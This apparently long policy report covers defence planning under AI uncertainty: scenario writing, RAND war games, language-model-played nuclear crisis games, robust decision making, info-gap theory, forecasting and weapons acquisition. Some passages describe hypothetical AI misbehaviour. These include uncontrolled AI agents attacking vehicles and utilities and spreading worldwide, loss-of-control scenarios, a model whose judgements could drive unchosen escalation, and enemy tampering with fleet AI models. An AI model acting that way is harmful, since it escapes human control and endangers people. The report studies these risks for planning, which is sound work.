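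Scenarios within one class differed about as much as the classes differed from one another. If that is right, a navy with a single scenario for an AI cyber attack has not covered the range of cyber attacks, because an enemy's deliberate attack and an accident caused by an AI agent might require quite different responses. But the team chose scenarios that varied as much as possible within each class, which must account for some of the variation. The class also clearly matters for some purposes, since the improvisation gap was much larger for loss of control than for cyber attacks. Mengesha and colleagues treat their results as tentative and present them mainly as a demonstration of the method.

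### Published futures and the pull of a good story

A ministry could save time by borrowing scenarios. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) offer five in *Advanced AI*, including one in which AI capabilities level off. They combined expert consultation with morphological analysis, the formal name for crossing uncertainties. Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight futures with AGI in RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents them as ways AGI could change geopolitics and the world order. The futures differ partly in how centralised AGI development is. That matters a great deal for alliances but much less for deciding when to replace a ship, so a navy would still have to write some scenarios of its own.

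In spring 2025 CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because these are increasingly plausible. They may be, but the evidence has to come from outside the exercise, because discussing a scenario doesn't show how likely it is.

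Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The rise of the futurists*, criticise policymakers who use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI. They see some value in thinking about what is possible instead of what is probable, because people misjudge probabilities in well-known ways. But scenario writers can make other mistakes, such as fixing on one story, overlooking its assumptions, or choosing exotic and emotionally fraught events. Montgomery and Nelson advise them to consult experts and include existing threats. Sarma and colleagues view fiction more favourably, noting that novelists imagined cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before either existed, although these successes were picked with hindsight.

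A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Suppose a navy has a 10% chance of losing a large ship to drones by 2040. If such a loss has a 20% chance of happening during a blockade and involving an attack planned by AI, the chance of the whole story is only 2%. Many people would still find the longer version more convincing because they can picture it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Planners can reduce the effect by writing every scenario, including the dull ones, at the same length and level of detail.

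### War games on advanced AI

RAND runs a series of games called "Day After AGI". In a typical game, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior officials who advise the president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss the crisis, learn how it has developed, and advise again. Three accounts of these games share the title *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover a cyber attack, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) a race to AGI, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of the same method with European governments.

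| Game | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 50 people in four groups | An unexplained cyber attack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading worldwide. |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Six groups | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. |
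| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | 119 people in ten groups | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. |
| FlowGPT (Shamir and colleagues) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyber attacks. A freely downloadable model with equal ability and few safeguards then appears. |

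In Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players favoured an international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare for war with China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

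The players of Two Moonshots were similarly divided by their beliefs about AI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage gave more weight to options that would help American developers but might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. The two governments in the earlier payoff table also chose differently because they trusted different forecasts.

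Without agreed thresholds, the European officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against that developer was awkward because, in the game, the state had funded it. This is some evidence for setting triggers in advance.

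The players in Shenk and colleagues' game gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

The US Army tried a looser format with executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the game was set during a cyber war in 2027 in which an enemy's AI adapted its attacks faster than human defenders could respond. Each executive suggested what to do, and officers asked questions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 lessons, none of them a product to buy. The biggest lesson was that the Army needed to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act on their own.

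The question is useful, but the game is weak evidence for giving AI agents more freedom. Its designers had assumed that people would be too slow, and some of the executives presumably work for companies that want to sell the agents.

### Games played by AI models

People's time is expensive, so a ministry can repeat a war game far more often with AI models as the players. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and more than 300 turns. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing. The researchers also varied the crisis, so that in some games backing down could cost a leader allies, and in others a leader feared a first strike or the fall of the regime.

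Such control can show whether changing the crisis changes the decisions, which is hard to test with a few groups of busy officials. But in these games the models make the decisions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game using language models should inform planning or doctrine without an auditable safety case, a documented argument for its safety that others can check. The problem is worst when a model also judges the results of each move, because its wording then helps determine what happens in the game. A model that describes ambiguous moves as hostile could produce an escalation that no player chose.

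Matlin would instead use these games to test the AI systems that advise decision-makers, which is a sensible use of the games now. If a headquarters relies on a model for advice, its commander needs to know how the model behaves in a simulated nuclear crisis, whether or not a human leader would do the same.

### What a game can and cannot show

Games are good at revealing options that planners have missed, especially when they are repeated with different people. If each group has a 30% chance of thinking of a useful response, the chance that at least one group thinks of it is 76% after four games (1 − 0.7⁴) and 97% after ten. One game can be enough to expose misunderstandings, such as two officials using "AGI" to mean different things, or friction between organisations that each expect the other to take charge.

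A game cannot show how likely a crisis is, because its designers decided that the crisis would happen. It is also a poor guide to how often leaders would make a given choice. If two of four groups recommended retaliation, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among similar groups would run from about 7% to 93%. Players also differ from real leaders, and they know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Only 17 of the 50 people in Robot Insurgency were current or former US officials, and two of the four groups had just three officials combined.

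There is much less evidence on whether scenarios and games improve decisions. RAND's note-takers record what the players discuss and what they wish they had, but the method doesn't compare the players with similar officials who didn't play. The Army plans to buy some of the AI tools suggested in its game and test them in two cyber defence units, which shows that games can change decisions but not that they improve them.

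Scenarios can also make preparations worse. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, which ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020. Its preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, which happened with COVID-19. A wider set of scenarios might have included that possibility, but ministers might not have paid to prepare for it.

A ministry could test the value of scenario work. It could give two similar teams the same budget and forecasts, have only one work through scenarios, and then ask outsiders to test both plans against futures that neither team had seen. This would show whether the scenarios had helped a team prepare for surprises, but not which plan was better for the real 2050.

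## Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

Scenarios and war games can show how a plan might fail, but a ministry still has to choose which force to buy. Its officials seldom agree on how likely each AI future is, so they can't pick the plan with the best average result. Several methods let them compare plans without agreeing on probabilities. The most developed is robust decision making, which combines the search for weak assumptions with computer simulation.

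### How robust decision making works

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the usual predict-then-act analysis "backward". Analysts start with one or more plans, often including the current one, and look for the futures in which each would fail.

The people involved first agree on their goals, the plans they could adopt, the things they cannot predict, and a model that estimates how each plan would do in a given future. A navy might compare three kinds of fleet by cost and military effect, and vary the speed of AI progress, the speed of adoption and the price of drones. Its officials need a range for each of these variables that is wide enough to include every serious view, but they don't have to agree on how likely any value is.

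A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. The officials compare the plans' trade-offs, such as a higher price for fewer failures. They use the results to improve the plans, then repeat the process until they choose one. The model has to calculate correctly what would happen under each plan in a given future, but it does not have to predict which future will occur. If every drone in the model wrongly reached its target, the results would be wrong in all the futures.

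A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007 to test a plan it had written two years earlier without considering climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the futures. Of six uncertainties, only a combination of three led to high costs: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it reaching underground reserves, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water. Unless all three occurred together, the plan should have done reasonably well.

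The agency then looked for improvements. Keeping the same plan but checking supply against demand every five years, and acting when the gap passed a set threshold, cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage for dry years reduced it to 25, and the agency chose this version. Adopting every enhancement would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. Nearly all of the improvement in the chosen version came from the rule for changing the plan, and that rule cost little at the start.

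The number of futures in which a plan fails depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so failing in 120 of 200 futures does not mean a 60% chance of failure. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by 10% or more. If analysts test drops spread evenly between zero and 20%, the plan fails in half the futures. If they extend the range to 40%, it fails in three-quarters of them, although neither the plan nor the climate has changed.

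### Munitions and submarines

Air forces have to decide how many weapons of each type to keep in stock without knowing which wars they will fight. According to Loeb (2005), the American process for buying precision munitions relied on a few specific scenarios and did not treat cost as an integral factor. Planners therefore could not easily see how a different mix of weapons would perform or what it would cost in other wars.

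*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied robust decision making to this problem. The team placed a fast model that assigns air-launched weapons to targets inside a program that generates military campaigns. They used the program to explore many thousands of futures, each a 20-year series of campaigns. They tested a broad range of munitions mixes, used the results to design better ones, and tested those too.

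Lempert and colleagues found one strategy, which they called "Big+Deter-Mixed", that was robust over a wide range of futures, and they examined it further in a moderate and an extreme scenario. Its robustness depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing those used in each campaign. A study of a single war would not show the effect of these rules. Suppose two air forces each keep 1,000 missiles and fire 800 in a war, and then one replaces 100 a year and the other 400. If a second war begins two years later, the first has 400 missiles and the second has 1,000.

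The team presented the work as a proof of concept. The result also holds only for the kinds of campaign the program could generate, so the recommended mix could still fail if a new use of AI changed which targets mattered.

A more recent defence study, Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah's *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), examines submarine crewing. Its hypothetical case is based on Australia's plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. A navy promotes from within, so it can't hire experienced submariners when a boat arrives. If it recruits too few people, the boats stay in port, and if it recruits too many, it pays for crews it can't use. The study treated the number of people who would leave the navy and the arrival date of each boat as deeply uncertain.

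A search program found 28 candidate strategies for recruitment and promotion, each with a different balance between available submarines and the cost of surplus staff. The researchers tested all of them in 20,000 futures. They judged each strategy by the availability it exceeded in 90% of futures and the cost it stayed below in 90%. A strategy failed if it produced fewer than five working submarines on average.

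Nobody can find the causes of failure by eye in 20,000 results per strategy, so analysts use software to search for simple conditions, such as "more than a certain share of sailors leave each year", that hold in most of the failures and few of the successes. They judge the conditions by coverage, the share of all failures that meet them, and density, the share of futures meeting them in which the strategy fails. If a strategy failed in 5,000 futures and the conditions held in 4,500, including 4,000 of the failures, coverage would be 80% and density 89%. A navy could use such conditions as signposts, monitoring them for warning that the strategy may fail.

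Turan and colleagues also compared two ways of finding candidate strategies. One searches for the strategies that do best in a best-estimate future, then tests them in the other futures. The other searches for robust strategies by testing each candidate in several futures during the search. The second produced more robust strategies but needed roughly ten times as much computing. Since the first took only about 24 hours of processor time on a desktop computer, a navy could easily run the second for a decision that lasts decades.

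The lack of a trustworthy model is a bigger obstacle than computing. The submarine model assumes constant salaries and departure rates, and includes no enemy. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended robust decision making to the US Air Force for investment choices. Participants in the project's workshop doubted that the service had suitable models, enough staff or the necessary skills. For technologies such as AI, the report suggested a mostly qualitative first test, with an estimate that the service could finish it in eight to twelve months. The scores in such a test come from expert judgement.

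### A worked comparison of three forces

Suppose a ministry can spend the same budget on mainly crewed platforms, a large number of cheap autonomous ones, or a mixture. The table shows an invented score out of 100 for each force in four futures. The number in brackets is the force's regret, which is how far its score falls below that of the best force for that future.

| Force | Slow progress | Fast progress, slow adoption | Fast adoption by both sides | Fast adoption by the rival alone | Largest regret |
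|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed platforms | 80 (0) | 70 (0) | 40 (45) | 20 (40) | 45 |
| Autonomous mass | 40 (40) | 50 (20) | 85 (0) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Mixed force | 70 (10) | 65 (5) | 70 (15) | 50 (10) | 15 |

If both sides adopt AI quickly, autonomous mass is the best force, scoring 85. Crewed platforms score 40, so their regret is 45. The mixed force is never the best choice, but it is always within 15 points of the best, so a ministry that wanted to limit its largest regret would choose it. Popper (2022) points out in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* that low regret does not guarantee a good result. If the rival alone adopts AI quickly, the best force scores only 60, and the ministry might lose a war whichever force it chose.

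The same scores can show how much the officials need to agree on. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only two of the futures are possible: slow progress, and fast adoption by both sides. Let p be the probability of fast adoption. The average scores are:

- crewed platforms: 80(1 − p) + 40p = 80 − 40p
- autonomous mass: 40(1 − p) + 85p = 40 + 45p
- mixed force: 70(1 − p) + 70p = 70

Crewed platforms beat the mixed force when 80 − 40p is more than 70, which means p is below 1/4. Autonomous mass beats it when 40 + 45p is more than 70, which means p is above 2/3. The mixed force is best between those values. An admiral who puts p at 30% and an analyst who puts it at 60% should therefore buy the same force, despite their disagreement about AI. They only need to agree that p is between 1/4 and 2/3. An official who puts p at 10% would still object, but the argument would be about whether fast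 adoption has at least a one-in-four chance.

A 2007 debate in Congress depended on a threshold of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had promised to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Congress wanted to know whether renewing the promise would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that renewal would be expensive. Renewal saved money at almost any other level of payment. Legislators could judge for themselves whether Congress would refuse to pay them after an attack.

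Fairly small changes in the scores could overturn the case for the mixed force. A mixed force needs two kinds of training and two sets of spare parts. If that lowered its score by 10 points in every future, it would average 60 in the two-future case. Crewed platforms would then beat it whenever p was below 1/2, and autonomous mass would beat it whenever p was above 4/9. Because these ranges overlap, the mixed force would not be the best choice at any probability. Its largest regret, 25 points, would still be lower than that of any other plan, so a ministry that minimised its largest regret would buy the mixed force even though nobody with a definite view of the odds would choose it.

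Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes a purely defensive force, designed for the fourth future, in which only the rival adopts AI quickly. It scores 95 there, but only 20, 20 and 30 in the other three futures. Its maximum regret is 60, so nobody would buy it. But it raises the best score in the fourth future from 60 to 95, which raises the mixed force's regret there from 10 to 45. Autonomous mass now has the lowest maximum regret, still 40. An official who wanted autonomous mass could therefore win the argument by adding the defensive force to the list.

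Adding a future can have a similar effect. If a cyber attack disabled the networks that autonomous vessels rely on, crewed platforms might score 60 and the other two forces 10. Those two would then each have a regret of 50, so crewed platforms, with a regret of 45, would become the choice. A ministry should therefore report how much each score would have to change to alter the decision, and fix its list of plans before it calculates any regrets.

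### Finding the largest error a plan can survive

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a different method, called info-gap decision theory. In *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (2015), Ben-Haim advises defence planners to identify the outcomes they must achieve, then choose the decision that achieves them over the widest range of surprise. They start from their best estimate and ask how wrong it could be before each plan fell below the required minimum. In symbols, the robustness of a plan q is

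ĥ(q) = max { h : R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h, ũ) }

Here ũ is the best estimate of something uncertain, u is a value it might have, and U(h, ũ) is the set of values within h of the estimate. R(q, u) is the result of plan q if the true value is u, and r is the required minimum. The planner chooses the plan with the largest ĥ.

Suppose a navy's best estimate is that an enemy will be able to send 40 drones at one of its ships. Plan A scores 90 against 40 drones and loses one point for every extra drone. Plan B scores 75 and loses one point for every four extra drones. If the navy requires a score of at least 60, plan A can tolerate 30 more drones than expected and plan B can tolerate 60, so B is more robust. If the navy requires 80, A can tolerate 10 more, while B fails even if the estimate is exactly right. The more robust plan changes at a requirement of 70, where both tolerate 20 extra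 drones. The navy can compare the plans this way by deciding how good a result it needs, without estimating the probability of a large attack.

Many security decisions lack numbers like these. For such cases, Ben-Haim's essay in the Samuel Neaman Institute's *Strategic Uncertainty in National Security* (2018) proposes rating each option on six qualities that tend to accompany robustness. These are resilience, redundancy, flexibility, adaptiveness, margin of safety and comprehensiveness. He uses them to compare surveillance of Muslim institutions and communities, stricter border control, and armed protection of vulnerable sites, given what the United States knew about al-Qaeda before September 2001. Protection rates medium for resilience, flexibility and margin of safety, while the other two options rate low. He concludes that no option is robust alone and that a combination should emphasise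 protection. Because Ben-Haim assigned the ratings himself and knew what had happened, the example illustrates the method but does not test it.

Critics, most persistently the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that info-gap searches only around the best estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, that estimate may be badly wrong, and a plan that does well near it may do badly almost everywhere else. Suppose that in the two-future case the ministry requires an average score of 60 and is choosing between crewed platforms and autonomous mass. Crewed platforms meet the requirement if p is at most 50%, and autonomous mass meets it if p is at least 44%. If the estimate of p is 20%, crewed platforms can tolerate an error of 30 percentage points, while autonomous mass fails at once. If the estimate is 80%, autonomous mass can tolerate an error of about 36 points, while crewed platforms fail. The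 choice of plan therefore depends on the estimate, which the officials dispute.

Defenders reply that the method sets no limit on the size of the error, and that planners have to start from what they know. Ben-Haim also recommends keeping several competing assessments and testing each policy against all of them. If the ministry repeated the calculation from 20% and from 80%, it would see both the conflict and the fact that the mixed force averages 70 at any probability. This largely answers the objection, but a planner who starts from many estimates does much of what robust decision making does by sampling the whole range. Info-gap is more useful for quantities with a decent estimate, such as the rate at which sailors leave, than for the arrival date of AGI, where published estimates differ by almost a century.

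### Flexible, adaptive and robust forces

Both methods test plans only against surprises somebody has described. Paul Davis of RAND sets a broader standard for the force itself, which should be flexible enough to take on different missions, adaptive enough to deal with circumstances nobody anticipated, and robust to shocks. An uncrewed vessel that can carry sensors, missiles or supplies is flexible. It is adaptive if its crew ashore can replace its software within weeks, and a fleet with spare vessels is robust to losing some of them.

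Davis wants policymakers to demand analysis that looks for such forces, and to make their organisations work this way as a matter of doctrine. Analysts would have to make sure that leaving something out because it was too uncertain did not critically affect their conclusions. For example, a fleet study might leave out the chance that an enemy has tampered with the fleet's AI models, because nobody has good data on it. The analysts would then have to check whether the fleet they recommend would still be acceptable if the models had been tampered with.

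The standard is hard to enforce because the supplier of almost any weapon can describe it as flexible. CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017) reports a set of definitions from two analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses that is easier to measure. They define adaptability as the ability to change, flexibility as what a change costs, and responsiveness as how long it takes. A navy could, for example, require that a vessel accept a new AI model within 30 days and for less than $1 million, then test whether it does. The two sets of definitions use "flexibility" differently, so a contract would have to say which meaning it intended.

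### The case for using probabilities anyway

The CNAS paper calls it a false choice to invest in adaptable equipment rather than in prediction, as writers such as Danzig prefer. A ship designer who leaves spare space and power for future equipment is betting on how much the future will differ from the present, and a good forecast would help the designer decide how much to leave.

There is solid evidence that trained forecasters do much better than chance on short, clearly worded questions. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, did better than prediction markets and intelligence analysts. Experiments within the project showed that training in probability, working in teams and identifying the best forecasters all improved accuracy.

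Numerical probabilities are also easier to use and check than words. CNAS gives the example of a UN warning in early 2017 that Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen would probably suffer famine. An official dividing aid among them would learn much more from probabilities of 60%, 85% and 90%. A forecast of "likely" cannot be scored, and if the forecaster repeats it a month later, readers cannot tell whether the estimated probability has risen.

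The strongest argument against leaving out probabilities is that planners still assume them without saying so. In the two-future case, a minister who buys crewed platforms is acting as if fast adoption had less than a one-in-four chance. Choosing which futures to test also involves judging likelihood, because planners leave out those they consider too unlikely. Ignoring probabilities can also lead to a worse choice. If fast adoption had only a 5% chance, crewed platforms would average 78 points and the mixed force 70. A ministry that looked only at its largest regret would choose the mixed force, giving up an average of eight points for protection it probably did not need.

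Supporters of robust methods reply that forecasters' good record comes from short-term questions. Nobody has scored a set of 20-year forecasts about AI in war, and superforecasters have underestimated progress in AI more than in other subjects. Popper argues that prediction fails when planners most need it, with many options and complex systems. He also warns that predictive models can create an illusion of control, and that leaders see less of the uncertainty than the analysts below them. A reported probability of 30% might mean that every analyst said 30%, or that half said 5% and half said 55%. In the two-future case, analysts divided in the second way would disagree about whether to choose crewed platforms or the mixed force.

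One of the CNAS examples supports the reply better than it supports CNAS's own argument. American officers had identified roadside bombs as a threat to light vehicles in Iraq by 2003, but the Pentagon did not make better-protected vehicles a priority until 2007. It then fielded more than 10,000 in under a year. CNAS argues that forecasts of the bombs' spread would have led to an earlier decision. They might have, but the Pentagon already knew about the threat and still took four years to decide.

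The two sides disagree less than it seems, because robust decision making also uses probabilities, but only at the end, when the analysis has shown which ones matter. RAND's *Managing Risk in USAF Force Planning* takes a similar approach, in which Air Force leaders openly judge the relative probabilities of several futures. A ministry could use trained forecasters for questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a rival will hold an exercise with 100 coordinated drones, and use bands for a fleet that will serve until 2065. It should still ask its officials for their own values of p. The dispute is settled if all their values fall inside the band, and otherwise the ministry knows what they disagree about.

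### Whether these methods improve decisions

Robust decision making has influenced some real choices. The Californian water agency adopted the improved plan, and Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis built support even among customers who doubted climate change. Many other water agencies have since started using the method. Congress renewed the terrorism insurance programme after a debate in which RAND says its analysis was very effective.

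This evidence comes from the method's developers, and it shows that the method influenced decisions but not that it improved them. The fall from 120 failures to 25 comes from the same model that the agency used to improve its plan, so an error in the model would affect both numbers. Congress might have renewed the programme anyway. The submarine study compares two versions of the method with each other but not with normal naval planning. The evidence for forecasting tournaments is stronger because their questions resolve and people can count the errors. Even so, a good forecast does not guarantee a better decision. CNAS studied a State Department bureau that used forecasts to help decide how much to invest in technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. The forecasts had the most effect when they differed from the office's consensus and came with a way of valuing the possible results.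 The study covers only one office and was done by people who favour forecasting.

There is even less evidence from defence. Popper wrote in 2022 that American national security had no example of a complete system for this kind of analysis. One reason he gives is that the armed services negotiate over the Pentagon's official planning scenarios. Once they have agreed on a set, nobody wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might weaken the case for some service's programme. Robust decision making would produce thousands of new scenarios to find those in which the plan performs poorly.

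Even a ministry that used the method well would struggle to prove afterwards that it had. In the table, the mixed force is second best in every future, so whatever happened, critics could correctly say that another force would have done better. Judging the choice fairly would also require knowing how the mixed force would have done in the futures that did not happen, and the only evidence about those comes from the same kind of model the ministry used to choose it.

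## Deciding what to buy and when to commit

A ministry that has settled on a mixed force still has to decide how much of it to order now. AI may make part of the force obsolete before it arrives if the ministry orders everything at once, but waiting may leave it with too few weapons. Danzig's last five propositions are rules for buying equipment when the forecast used to justify the purchase is likely to be wrong. A ministry can also work out when buying in stages is worthwhile.

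### How slowly weapons arrive

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major American weapons programmes. The 43 that have reached the field took an average of 11 years from programme start to the first usable units, and 17 others are expected to take more than 12. The dates for the remaining 15 are classified or unreported.

Small drones in Ukraine change much faster. The Strategist, an Australian website on defence policy, reports that new battlefield technology there lasted about seven months in 2022 before being replaced, but only four to six weeks by early 2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst quoted by the Washington think tank CEPA, put the cycle for new drones and new defences at two weeks to three months. AI models are also improving quickly by METR's measure, the length of task they can complete.

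| What | Time |
|---|---|
| Major US programme, from start to first usable units | 132 months |
| The same, for programmes still in development | 149 months |
| Planned service life of a US warship (2011) | 30 years, longer for carriers |
| Planned service life of US aircraft and ground vehicles (2011) | More than 20 years |
| Doubling of the length of task AI can complete (2019 to 2025) | About 7 months |
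| Life of new battlefield technology in Ukraine (early 2025) | 4 to 6 weeks |

At Ukraine's pace in early 2025, drone technology would go through roughly 100 to 140 generations during a 132-month programme. The comparison is a little unfair, because a small drone is far simpler than a destroyer and a hull does not need to change as often. The mismatch matters most for the parts of a ship that AI and drones affect directly, such as its software, sensors, radios and defences. Raska (2026) adds in *Caught Between* that doctrine and force structure also take years to change.

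Long programmes can also take years to fail. The Army ended the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. GAO attributes all three decisions to delays and development problems, so better forecasts of AI would not have saved these programmes. But a longer programme also leaves more time for circumstances to change.

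### Decide faster, but leave some choices open

A shorter programme doesn't require forecasting as far ahead, so Danzig's sixth proposition is that the Pentagon should speed up its decisions, while leaving some as late as possible. He notes that private companies seldom spend more than two or three years developing a product, because the market may have changed by then.

Danzig's main example is the Pentagon's slow purchase of better-protected vehicles for Iraq, where roadside bombs caused 50% to 80% of American deaths between summer 2005 and spring 2008. A National Defense University study cited by Danzig attributed the delay to resistance within the armed services. Some officers worried that the vehicles would tip over. More fundamentally, service leaders saw them as useful only in a kind of war they hoped would be short. Danzig takes no position on whether these objections were right,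 but he thinks more than two years was too long to resolve them. He proposes a second, standing procedure for emergencies, which the defence secretary could start when something unexpected happened. A navy could use such a procedure if a new AI model suddenly made its ships' networks easy to attack.

Leaving a choice open has a similar benefit. If a navy chooses a ship's computers two years before delivery instead of twelve, it has to predict only two years of progress in AI.

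Speed can mean starting before the technology is ready. Programmes on the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes and urgent purchases should finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and some finished without anything troops could use. Faster decisions also need people to make them, but 37 of the 48 programmes GAO examined more closely had lost staff.

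The same problem affects AI models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the demand that the Pentagon deploy new models within about a month. It also called for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not make any office responsible for this or provide money for it.

Danzig acknowledges that delaying choices makes it harder to set a budget, fit the parts of a system together and compare bids fairly. A shipbuilder that doesn't know how much power the computers will need has to include a margin or charge for changes later.

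### Make production agile

During the Cold War, the United States kept spare industrial capacity to make more of the weapons it already had. In his seventh proposition, Danzig argues that factories should also be able to switch to products nobody has planned for, as car plants and semiconductor foundries do.

He gives the example of a vaccine programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its researchers used "scaffolds", general-purpose production systems that make whichever protein a tailored virus carries the instructions for. The programme showed it could make a million units of a vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. Nobody had to predict the disease, because the same scaffold could produce many different proteins. DARPA was also trying to build armoured vehicles from standard components, so that a factory could switch quickly between designs.

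Ukraine has since shown how much agile production can increase output in a war. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year.

*Offset-X Evolved* makes a similar case for the United States. Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group chaired by Eric Schmidt. For technologies that change quickly, they want the Pentagon to value ease of manufacture above durability, and sometimes above performance, because a better generation will soon follow. They also want spare factory capacity so that production could expand in a crisis.

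Spare capacity costs money in peacetime, and a factory can't help in a war that ends before it reaches full production. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If an army used drones at that rate and its factories needed three months to switch to a new design, it would have to start with 600,000 in stock to last until the new ones arrived. Lyons and colleagues accept that stockpiles of critical weapons remain essential.

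Agile factories also depend on their suppliers, so a company that can redesign a drone in a week may still have to wait months for the motors. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme is buying small attack drones in a series of competitions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the programme's organisers designed the rounds partly to expose shortages of motors, batteries and radios.

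### Prefer equipment that can change

Some needs will change faster than any factory can respond, so Danzig's eighth proposition is to buy adaptable equipment. The American B-52 bomber, which he calls "essentially a flying box", has taken on weapons and missions its designers could not have imagined, whereas the F-22 fighter was designed precisely for a narrow mission. His contrast is slightly overstated, since GAO's assessment covers new sensors for the F-22 as well as new engines and a new radar for the B-52, although better sensors alone do not equip an aircraft for a new mission.

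An adaptable aircraft may be worse at any particular task, and Danzig accepts that specialised aircraft are better for air combat. The Pentagon also has trouble valuing adaptability because it judges equipment by its performance in agreed scenarios. Brown and Eremenko, who analyse space programmes, suggest valuing flexibility like a stock option, as the right to do something later.

Suppose spare space and electrical power add $5 million to the price of a ship but cut the cost of a later upgrade from $60 million to $20 million. The navy saves $40 million if it needs the upgrade, so the spare capacity is worth buying if the chance of that is more than 12.5% (5 ÷ 40), ignoring interest. Adaptability can therefore be worth paying for even when the navy will probably never use it.

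Danzig also wants troops to be able to modify their own equipment. In Normandy in 1944, American tanks exposed their thinly armoured undersides when they climbed over hedges, so soldiers improvised cutting devices to drive through instead. He suggests building vehicles with attachment points for extra armour. The equivalent for AI would be to let units adjust their own software. DARPA was already developing equipment that would learn to jam unfamiliar radios in the field. But testers' approvals of such systems would soon go out of date, as with generative models.

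Planners can sometimes buy equipment that doesn't depend on a particular prediction. Danzig proposed testing the blood of police officers and firefighters after their shifts, rather than relying on air sensors that look for known pathogens, because any successful biological attack would have to make people ill. A navy could similarly watch for engines that stop responding to commands, as well as for known malicious software. But watching for an attack's effects detects it only after it has begun to work.

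### Change the software and keep the ship

Modular design lets a navy replace parts of a ship without replacing the whole ship. Designers divide the ship into components with standard connections, so a new computer or sensor can fit where the old one was. The hull might serve for 30 years while the navy replaces the computers every five years and the AI model every few months.

American law requires major programmes that entered development after the start of 2019 to use modular design wherever practicable. GAO found that 13 of the 19 major programmes it examined, and 16 of the 23 on the faster route, expect to use it in full. The developers of one, a new nuclear cruise missile, want to be able to replace parts throughout the missile's life.

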